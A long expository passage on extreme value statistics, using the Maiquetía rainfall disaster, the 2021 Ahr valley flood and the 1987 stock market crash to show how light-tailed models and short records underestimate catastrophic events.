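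This is why Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003), in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling*, argue that methods which ignore uncertainty give over-optimistic forecasts. But averaging doesn't correct a model that rules out heavy tails. Under the Gumbel distribution only mu and tau can vary, and the averaged return period is still more than two million years. The averaged figure also depends on the prior. Sisson and colleagues found that the results usually change little if the prior is fairly flat, but a flat prior gives weight to values of xi that a hydrologist might consider too high for rainfall.

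Daily totals add information because a year can have several extreme days, but the yearly maximum includes only one of them. Coles and Pericchi used a threshold that about 4% of days exceed. Fitting their model is essentially equivalent to fitting the GPD.

Allowing for two seasons then cuts the return period from 260 to 130 years. The number of days per year above a high level is the sum of the two seasons' numbers, and far out in the tail nearly all of those days come from the season with the larger xi. An analyst who fits one tail to the whole year mixes the seasons and can miss this. With a return period of 130 years, the chance of at least one such day in 50 years is about one in three.

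### Why hydrologists used the Gumbel distribution

*Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall* (Koutsoyiannis, 2004) attributes the Gumbel distribution's popularity to both convenience and theory. The distribution has two parameters, simple formulas and a plot on which its values form a straight line. The maxima of many distributions that hydrologists use for ordinary rainfall also approach a Gumbel distribution as they are taken over longer blocks of time. But Koutsoyiannis found that this convergence can be extremely slow, so the distribution of annual maxima may still be far from Gumbel.

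Short records also make the Gumbel distribution look right even when the true tail is heavier. Koutsoyiannis simulated records of 30 yearly maxima with a true xi of 0.15, and a standard test failed to reject the Gumbel distribution in 75% of them. Checks of the Gumbel fit at Maiquetía had likewise shown no problem. Such a result means only that the data are compatible with a xi of zero, and they may be equally compatible with a xi of 0.15, which makes a 410 mm day thousands of times more likely.

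Koutsoyiannis collected 169 rainfall records from Europe and the United States, each with 100 to 154 years of data. The best-fitting xi was positive in 91% of them and averaged 0.10. The estimates for individual gauges ranged from −0.06 to 0.30, but estimates from simulated records that all had the same true xi varied about as much. The differences between gauges could therefore be mostly chance, and even a century of data from one site is too little to estimate xi well.

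Koutsoyiannis then rescaled the records and combined them into one sample of 18,065 yearly maxima. Standard methods gave a xi of 0.09 to 0.13, but their curves underestimated the largest values. A fit that gave more weight to those values produced a xi of 0.15, which Koutsoyiannis recommends for long return periods. The disagreement between methods in such a large sample suggests that the GEV is only approximately right for yearly rainfall maxima.

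The choice of distribution matters a great deal for a dam, though it hardly matters for a storm drain built for the 10-year rainfall. Engineers who accept a 1% chance of overtopping in 100 years must design the dam for the 10,000-year flood. At Athens, which has 143 years of data, the Gumbel estimate of the 20,000-year daily rainfall is half the GEV estimate. A day with 424 mm of rain there has a return period of 40 billion years under the Gumbel distribution and 37,000 to 300,000 years under the GEV, depending on the fitting method.

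None of the 169 gauges was in the tropics, and Koutsoyiannis called for long tropical records before extending the result. *Extreme rainfall characteristics at some locations in Venezuela* covers six other sites in the country and supports heavy-tailed models for some purposes but also the Gumbel distribution. The main objection is therefore to assuming a Gumbel distribution without evidence, since xi may be close to zero at some sites.

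### Clusters of rain and more than one kind of storm

All the models above describe single-day rainfall, but the disaster followed 820 mm of rain over three days. None of the models directly estimates the three-day total, which matters for landslides.

The usual way to deal with dependence between days is declustering, in which the analyst treats extreme days that are close together as one cluster and keeps only the largest. The extremal index, theta, is one divided by the average number of extreme days in a cluster. If a year has n days, the chance that none exceeds a high level x is approximately

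e^(−theta n P(X > x))

When extreme days come in clusters of three on average, theta is 1/3. For a given daily probability, clustering therefore means that fewer years have an extreme day, but those that do have more of them.

In *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, Süveges and Davison (2010) declustered the Maiquetía rainfall for December to April and fitted the GPD above two thresholds. They had already tested whether the gaps between extreme days matched the theory, and the results gave no reason to prefer either threshold. Standard errors are in brackets.

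| Share of days above threshold | xi without December 1999 | Return period of 410 mm (years) | xi with December 1999 | Return period of 410 mm (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.27 (0.14) | 600 | 0.50 (0.15) | 65 |
| 1% | −0.03 (0.14) | 30,000,000 | 0.27 (0.15) | 300 |

Both models fitted the pre-storm data acceptably. The theory favours the higher threshold, but that threshold gives an even longer return period than the Gumbel model does. Declustering and the GPD were therefore not enough to prevent the error.

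Süveges and Davison suggest that the record is a mixture of different kinds of storm. In an invented example of how a mixture can mislead, 95% of the clusters above a threshold have exponential excesses with a mean of 25 mm, and the excesses of the other 5% follow a GPD with a xi of 0.5 and a scale of 15 mm. Heavy-tailed clusters then make up about 5% of those that exceed the threshold by more than 50 mm, 13% at 100 mm, 73% at 200 mm and 99% at 300 mm. An analyst whose largest values are around 100 mm above the threshold sees mostly light-tailed storms. Raising the threshold within that range makes this problem worse, because it leaves fewer heavy-tailed storms to learn from.

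Süveges and Davison later fitted such a mixture to whole clusters, using a method that Süveges (2009) had developed in *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events*. The method first identifies the clusters and then describes their patterns with a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions of random proportions that add up to one. They suit clusters because each day receives a proportion of its cluster's rain. The fitting procedure alternates between calculating how likely each cluster is to belong to each type of pattern and re-estimating the types from those probabilities.

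*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) summarises the finding that rainfall since 1961 comes in three types of cluster, in proportions that vary with the season. One type consists of fairly long rainy spells and has a heavy tail. In the other two, the rain is concentrated on a single day and has an upper limit. The storm of December 1999 belongs to the long spells, which may arise when persistent winds carry moist air from a warm sea against the coastal mountains. Most of the other extreme days are due to local convection, in which rising warm air produces thunderstorms.

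This explains both the storm's size and its duration, which the single-day models do not. It also helps explain why *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) found only very weak dependence between successive days of heavy rain at Maiquetía. Single-day storms can dominate the average even if the most dangerous storms last for days.

The mixture is less convincing as a forecast, because Süveges and Davison fitted it to data that included December 1999. In their earlier GPD fits, adding that month raised xi from 0.27 to 0.50 at the lower threshold, so the weight of the heavy tail probably depends a lot on this one storm. Sornette and Ouillon call the storm a "dragon-king", their term for an extreme event from a different population than the rest. But the heavy-tailed type also includes other long rainy spells, so the storm was the largest member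 of a class already in the record. Analysts could in principle have studied that class before 1999.

### What analysts could have known before the storm

The risk of fixing xi at zero could have been recognised before the disaster. Coles and Pericchi open their paper by admitting that it is easy to be wise after a catastrophe, but their shorter return periods use only rainfall from before it. The GEV dates from 1955, and statisticians had published threshold models for environmental data by 1990. In 1999, Koutsoyiannis reported a xi of 0.13 from 95,000 station-years of rainfall that another hydrologist, Hershfield, had analysed in 1961.

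Belzile and Davison cite reports that 282 mm fell at Maiquetía on consecutive days during floods in February 1951, and that El Infiernito, a nearby mountain station, recorded 529 mm in one day. A mountain station can be much wetter than a coastal airport, but the 529 mm reading should still have cast doubt on a return period of millions of years for 410 mm.

The 130-year return period is much less secure. Coles and Pericchi chose their threshold and their two seasons after the storm, and Süveges and Davison found signs of a problem at that threshold. The choice of two seasons has better support. Sisson and colleagues estimated the number of seasons from the pre-1999 data. They found an 87% probability of two seasons and almost none of one, and the return period stayed at 130 years.

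Belzile and Davison's analysis of the earlier data was far less alarming. They fitted the GPD to the 142 daily totals above 27 mm recorded before December 1999 and estimated that the largest daily total in 50 years has a median of 148 mm, with a 95% confidence interval of 109 to 247 mm. The interval covers only uncertainty about the median, so the actual maximum in a given 50 years could be higher. Still, this analysis would have given little reason to expect 410 mm.

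Cautious methods also have an advantage in any comparison made after a disaster, because they give extreme events a higher probability everywhere. Sisson and colleagues concede that their position is easy to take for people who don't have to pay for the structures. The disaster at Maiquetía can't show which estimate of the 100-year daily rainfall is right for San Juan, where no comparable disaster had occurred. The Gumbel estimate there is 232 mm and the averaged GEV estimate is 416 mm.

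Researchers also chose to study Maiquetía because of the disaster, and an event that is rare at any one gauge is more likely to occur at one of many. Among 100 independent gauges, an event with a return period of 4,280 years at each one occurs about every 43 years, so the storm is only weak evidence against the 4,280-year estimate. But an event with a return period of 17.6 million years occurs at one of the 100 gauges only about every 176,000 years, so the Gumbel estimate is implausible even after accounting for how the site was chosen.

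The same selection makes estimates that include the storm too pessimistic, because the record ends with its largest value. Belzile and Davison corrected for this by assuming that data collection would have stopped on the first day with more than 282 mm. With this correction, they could reject a median 50-year maximum above 410 mm at about the 2% level. That median is the level with a 72-year return period, so the result counts against the return periods of 65 to 70 years that some models give the storm when the data include it.

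Even with an estimated return period of 130 years for the storm, engineers designing for the 100-year rainfall would not have prepared for its full force. Coles and Pericchi claim only that design figures from their analysis might have reduced the damage.

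## The Ahr valley flood of July 2021: a record too short

The Ahr is a small river that drains the Eifel hills of western Germany into the Rhine. On average it carries 6.9 cubic metres of water a second (m³/s) past the village of Altenahr. *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the district yearbook Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler, gives the official 100-year discharge before July 2021 as 241 m³/s. On the night of 14 July 2021 the river carried three to five times as much. The flood killed 134 people in the valley and destroyed or badly damaged nearly 9,000 buildings.

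The state environment agency fitted the GEV and estimated xi from the data, whereas hydrologists in Venezuela had fixed xi at zero. But the agency's continuous measurements began only in 1946, 36 years after the last great flood, in 1910.

### The floods that the official figure left out

*Reconstructing peak discharges of historic floods of the river Ahr, Germany* (Roggenkamp and Herget, 2014) estimated the size of earlier floods from marks that residents made on buildings. One house in Dernau, a few kilometres downstream of Altenahr, has marks for 1804 and 1910. The table gives the estimates for Altenahr in m³/s.

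| Flood | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 1804 | 850 | 1,090 | 1,440 |
| 24 June 1888 | 230 | 280 | 360 |
| 13 June 1910 | 410 | 500 | 630 |
| 16 January 1918 | 190 | 240 | 300 |
| 11 January 1920 | 140 | 170 | 220 |

A flood mark shows how high the water stood, and a hydrologist has to convert the height into a discharge. Discharge is the area of the river's cross-section multiplied by the speed of the water. The usual formula for the speed is Manning's:

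speed = R^(2/3) S^(1/2) / n

R is the cross-section's area divided by the length of its wetted edge, S is the slope and n is the roughness of the bed and banks. Nobody can now measure how rough the valley floor was in 1804, so Roggenkamp and Herget tried a range of values, which produced the low and high estimates. The 1804 figures are also uncertain because the only estimate is for Dernau. *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues, 2022) reduced it by 10% to get a value for Altenahr, because other floods were about that much smaller there than at Dernau.

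The 2021 peak is uncertain too, because the flood destroyed the Altenahr gauge before the water reached its highest level. In the first days, the disaster research centre CEDIM thought the flood might have been about as large as that of 1910 (*Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021*, 2021). A later reconstruction from flood marks gave 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s. The state agency's report, *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022), puts the peak at 750 to 1,000 m³/s. The water at the gauge reached about 10 metres, against an earlier record of 3.7 metres, but debris blocking the bridges had raised the level by two to three metres.

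Apart from CEDIM's early comparison with 1910, all these estimates for 1804 and 2021 are more than three times the official 100-year discharge. *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agency knew of the old floods but left them out because it used only the continuous series. The largest flood in that series, in June 2016, reached 236 m³/s.

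### A return period of 100 million years

Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted the GEV to the 74 yearly maxima from 1946 to 2019. The curve matched the measurements very well and had a xi of 0.06. It gave a 100-year discharge of 227 m³/s, close to the official figure, and a 1,000-year discharge of 322 m³/s. They assumed that the 2021 flood was as large as the middle estimate for 1804, and the curve gave a flood of that size a return period of more than 100 million years.

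This estimate is implausible even if the 2021 peak was only 750 m³/s, the agency's lowest figure. The published discharges imply a location mu of about 73 m³/s and a scale tau of about 29 m³/s. With those values, a flood of 750 m³/s has a return period of about two million years, and the 1910 flood, at 500 m³/s, has a return period of about 37,000 years.

Officials also mapped an "extreme" flood, defined as 1.26 times the 100-year discharge. On the fitted curve, this is 286 m³/s, with a return period of 419 years. Yet three floods exceeded it in the 218 years from 1804 to 2021. An analyst could have spotted the problem before 2021, because two of the three were already marked on the walls of the house in Dernau.

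The good fit showed only that the GEV described floods of up to 236 m³/s. It was not evidence about larger floods, because the 74 years of measurements happened to fall entirely within the 111-year gap between two great floods.

### Adding five old floods

Historical floods can't simply join the list of yearly maxima. People mark the largest floods and forget the rest, so a list with five old floods and no ordinary years would make great floods look far too common. Vorogushyn and colleagues therefore filled in the missing years by a bootstrap. They repeated the following steps 10,000 times:

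1. Draw a discharge for each of the five floods from the range between its low and high estimates, with every value in the range equally likely. All five take the same relative position. If the 1804 flood is a quarter of the way up its range, at about 1,000 m³/s, then the 1910 flood is a quarter of the way up too, at 465 m³/s.
2. Set a threshold at the smallest of the five, which in this example is 160 m³/s. The method assumes that any larger flood since 1804 would have left a trace.
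3. Fill each remaining year before 1946 with a randomly chosen measured maximum from below the threshold.
4. Fit the GEV to the whole series of filled-in, historical and measured years, and record the results.

The floods share a relative position because an error in the assumed roughness would probably affect them all in the same direction. If each flood were drawn independently, high and low errors would partly cancel, and the results would look more certain than they are.

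The starting year also matters. A series that begins with the flood of 1804 begins with one of its largest values, which makes such floods look too frequent, just as the rainfall record at Maiquetía looks too extreme because it ends with the storm. Vorogushyn and colleagues corrected for this by starting the series earlier. They set the length of the period before measurements began to

M = L + (L + N − 1)/k

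L is the 142 years from 1804 to 1946, N is the 74 years of measurements, and k is the number of historical and measured floods above the threshold. The added term is roughly the average gap between these floods. If k is 10, the term adds about 22 years before 1804. Across the 10,000 runs, the whole series was 228 to 260 years long.

The next table compares the two fits. The right-hand column gives the median of the runs and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle 90% of them. The range for xi is approximate.

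| | Gauge data only | With five old floods |
|---|---|---|
| xi | 0.06 | 0.26 (0.1 to 0.4) |
| 100-year discharge (m³/s) | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year discharge (m³/s) | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of 1,090 m³/s (years) | over 100 million | 8,663 (2,645 to 58,731) |

Almost all of the change comes from xi. The median discharges in the right-hand column imply a location of about 65 m³/s and a scale of about 28 m³/s, nearly the same as before. Including the old floods hardly changes the estimate for an ordinary year, but it almost doubles the estimated size of the 1,000-year flood.

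They also change the meaning of the official extreme scenario. Vorogushyn and colleagues write that its return period falls from 419 to 221 years, but the 221-year figure is for a larger flood of 397 m³/s, 1.26 times the new 100-year discharge. The old scenario of 286 m³/s is below the new 100-year discharge and has a return period of only about 70 years on the new curve.

The 90% range accounts for uncertainty in the reconstructions and for sampling variation, but not for the possibility that the GEV is the wrong distribution or that ordinary floods before 1946 differed from later ones.

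### Summer floods and winter floods

Vorogushyn and colleagues doubted their second fit. The floods of 1804 and 1910 both lay outside its 90% range, because the many small floods in each series largely determined the curve. The reconstructed flood of 1804 was about as large as that of 2021. If the return period of such a flood were 8,663 years, the chance of one occurring in the 217 years before 2021 would be only about 2.5%.

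One explanation is that the floods of 1804 and 2021 were bad luck. Another is that the largest floods have a different cause from the rest. Most yearly maxima at Altenahr occur between November and April, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in June or July. Rare summer weather, or soils that shed an unusually large share of the rain, may produce floods that can't be estimated well from the winter ones. In that case a single GEV is the wrong model, and extreme floods could be much more likely than it implies.

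A series of yearly maxima makes such a mixture hard to see. If a river reaches 120 m³/s in January and 100 m³/s in July, only the January flood enters the series, and the analyst loses information about summer floods. A mixed distribution avoids this by using the largest flood of each half-year. The year's maximum M stays below x only if both half-years stay below it, so if the two are independent,

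P(M ≤ x) = F_winter(x) · F_summer(x)

The season with the heavier tail accounts for nearly all of the very largest values, as with the two rainfall seasons at Maiquetía. At Altenahr that season could be summer, even though most yearly maxima come in winter.

Berkler and colleagues tried both approaches at Altenahr, including the old floods and the 2021 flood, for which they assumed a peak of 1,000 m³/s. A single GEV gave a return period of about 850 years, and a mixed distribution gave 450 to 550 years. They described these results as preliminary.

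The single GEV distribution fitted by Vorogushyn and colleagues gives a return period of roughly 6,000 years for a flood of 1,000 m³/s. The agency's estimate is 850 years, and most of the difference probably comes from including the 2021 flood in the data. Including it makes the agency's estimate more useful for planning, but less useful as evidence of what analysts could have calculated before the flood. Without historical floods or a mixed distribution, Berkler and colleagues couldn't obtain a usable fit. The 2021 flood lay far outside the confidence range of every distribution they fitted to the gauge series.

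The mixed distribution requires enough data for each season. At Altenahr, the summer tail depends mainly on a handful of floods, and the magnitudes of the two largest were reconstructed.

### What short records do to xi

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, measured the effect of record length in 15,137 series of yearly rainfall maxima from around the world. The average xi rose from 0.077 in records of 40 to 50 years to 0.116 in records of at least 121 years, and the share of records with a positive xi rose from 72% to 91%. Short records therefore make tails look lighter on average.

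Long records might come from different climates than short ones, which could also produce this pattern. But Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also took 5,049 records of at least 80 years and cut them into pieces of 10 to 115 years. The average xi still rose with length, and it closely followed the curve

average xi = 0.114 − 0.69 L^(−0.98)

where L is the length in years. The average is 0.04 for 10 years and 0.10 for 74 years, and it approaches 0.114 as records get longer.

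The scatter shrinks more slowly. Its standard deviation follows 0.045 + 1.27 L^(−0.70), where 0.045 represents real differences between places. For a 74-year record, it is about 0.11, ten times the average bias at that length. So if floods behave at all like rainfall in this respect, the main danger in a record as long as Altenahr's is an unlucky sample.

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis propose a correction that addresses both problems:

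corrected xi = 0.114 + [0.045/s(L)] · [estimated xi − m(L)]

Here m(L) and s(L) are the average and standard deviation for records of length L. For a 74-year rainfall record, the correction raises an estimate of 0.06 to about 0.10 and lowers one of 0.26 to about 0.18. It relies on the site being similar to the others. It would not have been enough on the Ahr, because if we keep the location and scale of the first fit and raise xi to 0.10, the 2021 flood still has a return period of more than three million years.

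Flood tails differ more between rivers than rainfall tails do between gauges. Zaerpour, Papalexiou and colleagues (2024), in *How extreme are flood peak distributions?*, fitted the GPD to 4,482 river records of 30 to 213 years. As records got longer, the estimates of xi varied less, and their average settled at a value that depended on the type of river. This value was lowest for rivers fed mainly by snow, at 0.074, and highest for rivers that run dry part of the time, at 0.384. Far out in the tail, a flood with a return period ten times as long is 1.2 times as large at the lower value and 2.4 times as large at the higher one. An analyst with a short record can therefore use records from other rivers, but only those of a similar type.

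Climate models can also lengthen a record. Ludwig and colleagues used about 12,500 simulated years of rainfall over central Europe and found that estimates of rare rainfall levels based on observations alone were substantially too low.

### The case for leaving old floods out

The agency's choice followed common practice. German guidance on flood statistics recommends using historical information, but the rules for hazard maps do not require it. Vorogushyn and colleagues found little sign that German authorities used it systematically. There are serious arguments for leaving historical information out.

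The Ahr has changed since 1804. According to the heritage database KuLaDig, engineers altered the middle Ahr in the 1830s and straightened the river at Bodendorf between 1880 and 1899. A railway and growing villages later narrowed the bed and took over parts of the floodplain. Roggenkamp and Herget say their main challenge was reconstructing the former floodplain and channel. If their cross-section for 1804 is wrong, their discharge estimate is wrong too. The range in the table reflects only the uncertainty about roughness.

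Critics can also object that the data are uneven, because flood marks depend on who made them and which houses survived, whereas a gauge measures every year in the same way. Collecting and converting the marks takes considerable work. The climate may also have changed since then. Rivers have flood-rich and flood-poor periods, and a great flood from a flood-rich period may be of little use for estimating today's risk.

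But more than half of the gauge maxima that Vorogushyn and colleagues analysed are estimates. They had measured peaks only from 1991 onwards, and they estimated the peaks for the 45 years before that from daily averages. Peaks and daily averages were closely related in the later years.

The errors also differ greatly in size. The high estimate for 1804 is 1.7 times the low one, while leaving out that flood and the other four changes the return period of a flood like that of 2021 by a factor of more than 10,000. A 1,000-year discharge of 322 m³/s is too low whether the river carried 850 or 1,440 m³/s in 1804. The bootstrap also handles much of the unevenness, since it assumes only that people recorded every flood above the threshold. That assumption is safer for a flood of 500 m³/s than for one of 170 m³/s.

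Changes in the valley and the climate suggest that the rain of 1804 could cause a larger flood today, so the old floods may not overstate the current risk. A narrower floodplain stores less water, which tends to raise the peak downstream. When Ludwig and colleagues simulated the storm of July 2021 in a climate two degrees warmer, rainfall over the area rose by 18% and the flood peak at Altenahr rose by 39%. These changes are also a reason to distrust any single return period, because calculating one means assuming that conditions stay the same.

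Vorogushyn and colleagues recommend checking each old flood before using it. They also propose drawing the largest reliably documented flood on hazard maps as a separate line. The line would warn residents and emergency services even if statisticians could not agree on the flood's probability.

### Traces in the floodplain

A newer study of sediments in the Ahr floodplain takes the record back about 1,500 years. Geographers and geophysicists led by Christoph Zielhofer of Leipzig University found deposits from the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021, and from a previously unknown flood around the end of the fifth century. Judging by the sediments, the four floods were of comparable intensity. The German science news service idw reported the results in *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026).

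This evidence does not depend on flood marks or on anyone's decision to record a flood. It is incompatible with the first GEV fit, under which even a flood like the one in 1910 would occur about once in 37,000 years. It agrees much better with the second fit, which gives a flood of 500 m³/s a return period of about 500 years, so we would expect about three in 1,500 years.

The sediments are less informative about how often a flood as large as that of 2021 occurs. The 1804 and 1910 floods fall in the same class, although their reconstructed peaks differ by a factor of two. Small and medium floods left no lasting deposits, so the study has no data from ordinary years, which a GEV fit needs. The count of four floods is also a minimum, because later floods may have washed away some older deposits. Three of the four date from the last 218 years, which would be surprising if such floods were equally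 likely throughout the period and all had left lasting traces.

The historian Martin Bauch compared the sediments with written reports that go back to the Middle Ages. The severe floods showed no clear link to the climate history of central Europe, which weakens the objection that these floods belong to an unusual period. They occurred mainly in summer, as expected under the hypothesis of two kinds of flood.

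### The maps before and after 2021

In Germany, the estimate of the 100-year discharge legally determines where building is restricted. The map of the extreme flood covers a wider area and guides evacuation planning. German states define that flood differently. Brandenburg uses the 200-year flood, while Baden-Württemberg's method gives a return period of about 1,000 years.

The old extreme map for the Ahr showed little flooding in the built-up parts of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, home to 69 of the 134 people who died. Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated a flood of 1,090 m³/s, which covered large parts of the town and nearly matched the area flooded in 2021. The remaining difference was partly due to the blocked bridges, which no estimate of xi can predict. Vorogushyn and colleagues consider it speculative whether a better map would have changed the course of the disaster, because that depended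 on decisions by local emergency services.

Officials have since raised the 100-year discharge. In August 2023 a committee of the German parliament heard that a new model of the river would have to assume twice as much water for a 100-year flood as before, according to Bundestag's *Protokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023). Engineers would have to design new bridges for that amount. Doubling the previous 241 m³/s gives about 480 m³/s, well above the 269 to 365 m³/s that Vorogushyn and colleagues had calculated without the 2021 flood.

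The higher figure affects how much protection rebuilding can provide. Kreis Ahrweiler's *Fazit und Ausblick* (2024), a set of planning slides for one village on the river, concludes that restoring and widening the channel would let the revised 20-year flood pass without damaging the built-up area. Protection against the revised 100-year flood would need further measures and the landowners' agreement.

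In December 2025 the state parliament passed a water law that ties building restrictions to the hazard maps. In areas at risk of flooding, the law itself designates the 100-year flood zone shown on the maps. Hochwasserpartnerschaft Ahr's *Protokoll* (2025), the minutes of a workshop for towns along the river, gives the planned start dates as early 2026 for the law and one year later for its rule on flood zones.

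## The 1987 stock market crash and the tail index of share returns

On Monday 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 20.5%. After the crash, analysts used share returns to ask how often to expect a one-day fall of about 20%. They had thousands of observations, because a stock exchange produces new prices every trading day, whereas the gauge on the Ahr supplied only 74 yearly maxima.

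Chandrashekaran (1998) put the index's average daily return over two decades at 0.066% and its standard deviation at 0.96%. The crash was therefore a fall of about 21 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such a day is implausibly small, at less than 1 in 10^100.

A power law gives more reasonable answers, but they depend on alpha. Before the crash, the index had fallen by more than 5% in a day in two of the 28 years from 1960 to 1987, or about once in 14 years. A fall of 20.5% is 4.1 times as large as a fall of 5%, so under a power law it is 4.1^alpha times as rare.

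| alpha | How many times rarer than a 5% fall | Return period of a 20.5% fall (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 235 |
| 3 | 69 | 965 |
| 4 | 283 | 3,960 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 16,200 |

Jansen and de Vries (1991), in *On the Frequency of Large Stock Returns*, estimated the tail from the largest returns alone. Earlier researchers agreed that share returns have heavy tails but disagreed about which distribution to use, and the candidates were hard to test against each other because none was a special case of another. Extreme value theory let Jansen and de Vries compare the tails within one framework. They found that at least the first two moments exist, so the variance is finite and alpha is above 2. They then calculated the probabilities of large returns to put the crash in historical perspective. But an alpha above 2 is compatible with every return period in the table except the shortest.

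### What the data showed on the Friday before

In 1998 McNeil published an analysis of the S&P 500 that used only pre-crash data. *Maxima and Worst Cases* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005) sets out the calculation as an analyst could have done it on the evening of Friday 16 October 1987. The index had lost 9.21% that week and 5.25% on the Friday alone, its largest one-day fall since 1962.

Fitting the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV) to the largest daily fall of each year from 1960 to 1987, 28 maxima in all, gave a shape parameter xi of 0.33 (standard error 0.21), a location of 1.97% and a scale of 0.67%. Under this fit, the chance that the next year's largest fall would exceed the 1962 record of 6.68% was 2.7%. The 40-year loss, which a year's largest fall exceeds once in 40 years on average, was 6.83%. On the first trading day after the data ended, the index fell 20.5%, three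 times the 1962 record. The same parameters give a 50-year loss of 7.4% and a return period of about 1,000 years for a fall of 20.5%.

The best estimate of the 50-year loss was far below the loss in the crash, but it was also very uncertain. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil recommend a confidence interval based on the profile likelihood. For each candidate value of the 50-year loss, the analyst finds the best-fitting GEV with that 50-year loss. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose GEV has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. For these 28 maxima, the interval runs from about 5% to about 23%, so it includes the crash, close to the upper end.

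An analyst who reported the whole interval for the 50-year loss would have warned that it could be as large as 20%. But the interval also included losses smaller than the fall on the Friday before the crash, so it was a poor guide to how much capital a bank should hold. *The magnitude of a market crash can be predicted* (Novak and Beirlant, 2006) argues that extreme value methods help to show whether the data on the eve of the crash revealed its possible size. The yearly maxima support only a weaker claim than that title, because they did not rule out a 20% fall but gave no reason to expect one.

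The crash may have been the same kind of event as other large falls. *Mandelbrot's Extremism* notes that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost more than twice as much that day as on any other day from 1954 to 2004. Gaps this large are fairly common under a power law. The largest of many independent draws is more than twice the second-largest with probability 2^(−alpha), or one in eight when alpha is 3.

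### Turbulent periods and overstated precision

The GEV fit did not account for the turmoil already in the market that Friday. Large returns cluster, both within single markets and across countries. Frahm (2018), in *How Often Is the Financial Market Going to Collapse?*, found that simultaneous large losses in G7 stock markets were concentrated in times of crisis.

Analysts usually describe this pattern with a GARCH model (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity). It treats each day's return r as the product of a volatility s and a random shock e with variance 1:

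r_t = s_t e_t

s_t² = w + a r_(t−1)² + b s_(t−1)²

A large gain or loss today raises tomorrow's volatility, and this effect fades more slowly the closer a + b is to 1.

This mechanism can produce a heavy tail even when the shocks have a light one. Iglesias and Linton (2009), in *Estimation of Tail Thickness Parameters from GJR-GARCH Models*, give the equation that determines alpha, where E stands for the average over all shocks:

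E[(a e² + b)^(alpha/2)] = 1

If a + b = 1, alpha is 2, because the average of e² is 1. For normal shocks and an alpha of 4, the left side is 3a² + 2ab + b², which is almost exactly 1 when a is 0.10 and b is 0.89. With a at 0.10, raising b from 0.89 to 0.90 therefore lowers alpha from about 4 to 2.

Clusters also reduce the information in the data. *Estimating the extremal index through local dependence (2015)* examines a GARCH model of the German DAX index from 1991 to 1998. The model's extremal index is about 0.3, which means extreme days come in clusters of about three on average. One estimate made directly from the returns was 0.48, which corresponds to clusters of about two.

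Kearns and Pagan (1997), in *Estimating The Density Tail Index For Financial Time Series*, simulated dependent returns and found that the usual standard error makes the Hill estimate look much more precise than it is. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, in *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, report that for an integrated GARCH model, in which a + b = 1, the estimate's true standard deviation can be seven to eight times what the usual formula gives.

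Suppose an analyst estimates an alpha of 3 from the 500 largest losses. The usual standard error is 3/√500, or 0.13, so an alpha of 2 seems to be ruled out. If the true error is seven times as large, it is 0.94, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8. The 500 losses then give only as much precision as about ten independent losses would.

A factor of seven or eight probably overstates the problem for many share returns, because it comes from an extreme case in which shocks to volatility never fade from the forecast. Resnick and Stărică (1998), in *Tail Index Estimation for Dependent Data*, proved that the Hill estimate still approaches the true value for a simpler relative of the GARCH model. Iglesias and Linton cite a 2006 theorem by J. B. Hill (not the inventor of the estimator) showing that if the shocks of a GARCH model are independent, the variance of the Hill estimate in large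 enough samples is the same as for independent data. In more general cases the variance is larger.

These theorems describe the limit as samples grow, while Kearns and Pagan simulated finite samples. *On Adaptive Tail Index Estimation for Financial Return Models* supports their concern about real applications. In its simulations, dependence increased the estimation error, which could remain substantial even in larger data sets. An analyst can therefore rely on the Hill estimate to approach the true tail index as the sample grows, but should not take the standard error that most software prints beside it at face value.

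Using yearly maxima avoids much of this problem. As Jondeau and Rockinger (2003) explain, the distribution of the maxima of dependent returns still approaches a GEV as long as the process does not change over time. Dependence changes only the GEV's location and scale, through the extremal index, and leaves xi the same. However, 28 years of prices provide only 28 yearly maxima, which is why the 1987 interval was so wide.

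### Can an estimate of 3 hide an infinite variance?

Jansen and de Vries's finding of a finite variance contradicted Benoit Mandelbrot's 1963 theory that price changes follow a stable distribution. A stable distribution keeps its shape when independent draws from it are added together. This gives the theory some appeal, because a day's return is the sum of many small price changes. The alpha of a stable distribution is at most 2. When alpha is 2, the distribution is normal, and at lower values the variance is infinite.

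Mandelbrot and, two years later, Eugene Fama presented evidence for an alpha of about 1.7. Most later studies used only the largest returns and found values near 3, and many researchers concluded that returns could not follow a stable distribution. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. Weron simulated samples of 10,000 draws from stable distributions and read the Hill estimate off the flat part of the plot.

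| True alpha | Hill estimate of alpha |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| 1.8 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| 1.95 | 4.4 to 4.6 |

An analyst would therefore get an estimate near 3 from a stable distribution with an alpha of 1.8. This error makes a crash look much too rare, because a fall of 20.5% is 56 times as rare as a fall of 5% at an alpha of 2.85, but only 13 times as rare at 1.8.

The reason is that the power law begins very far out. For a symmetric stable distribution with a scale of 1, the upper tail is approximately

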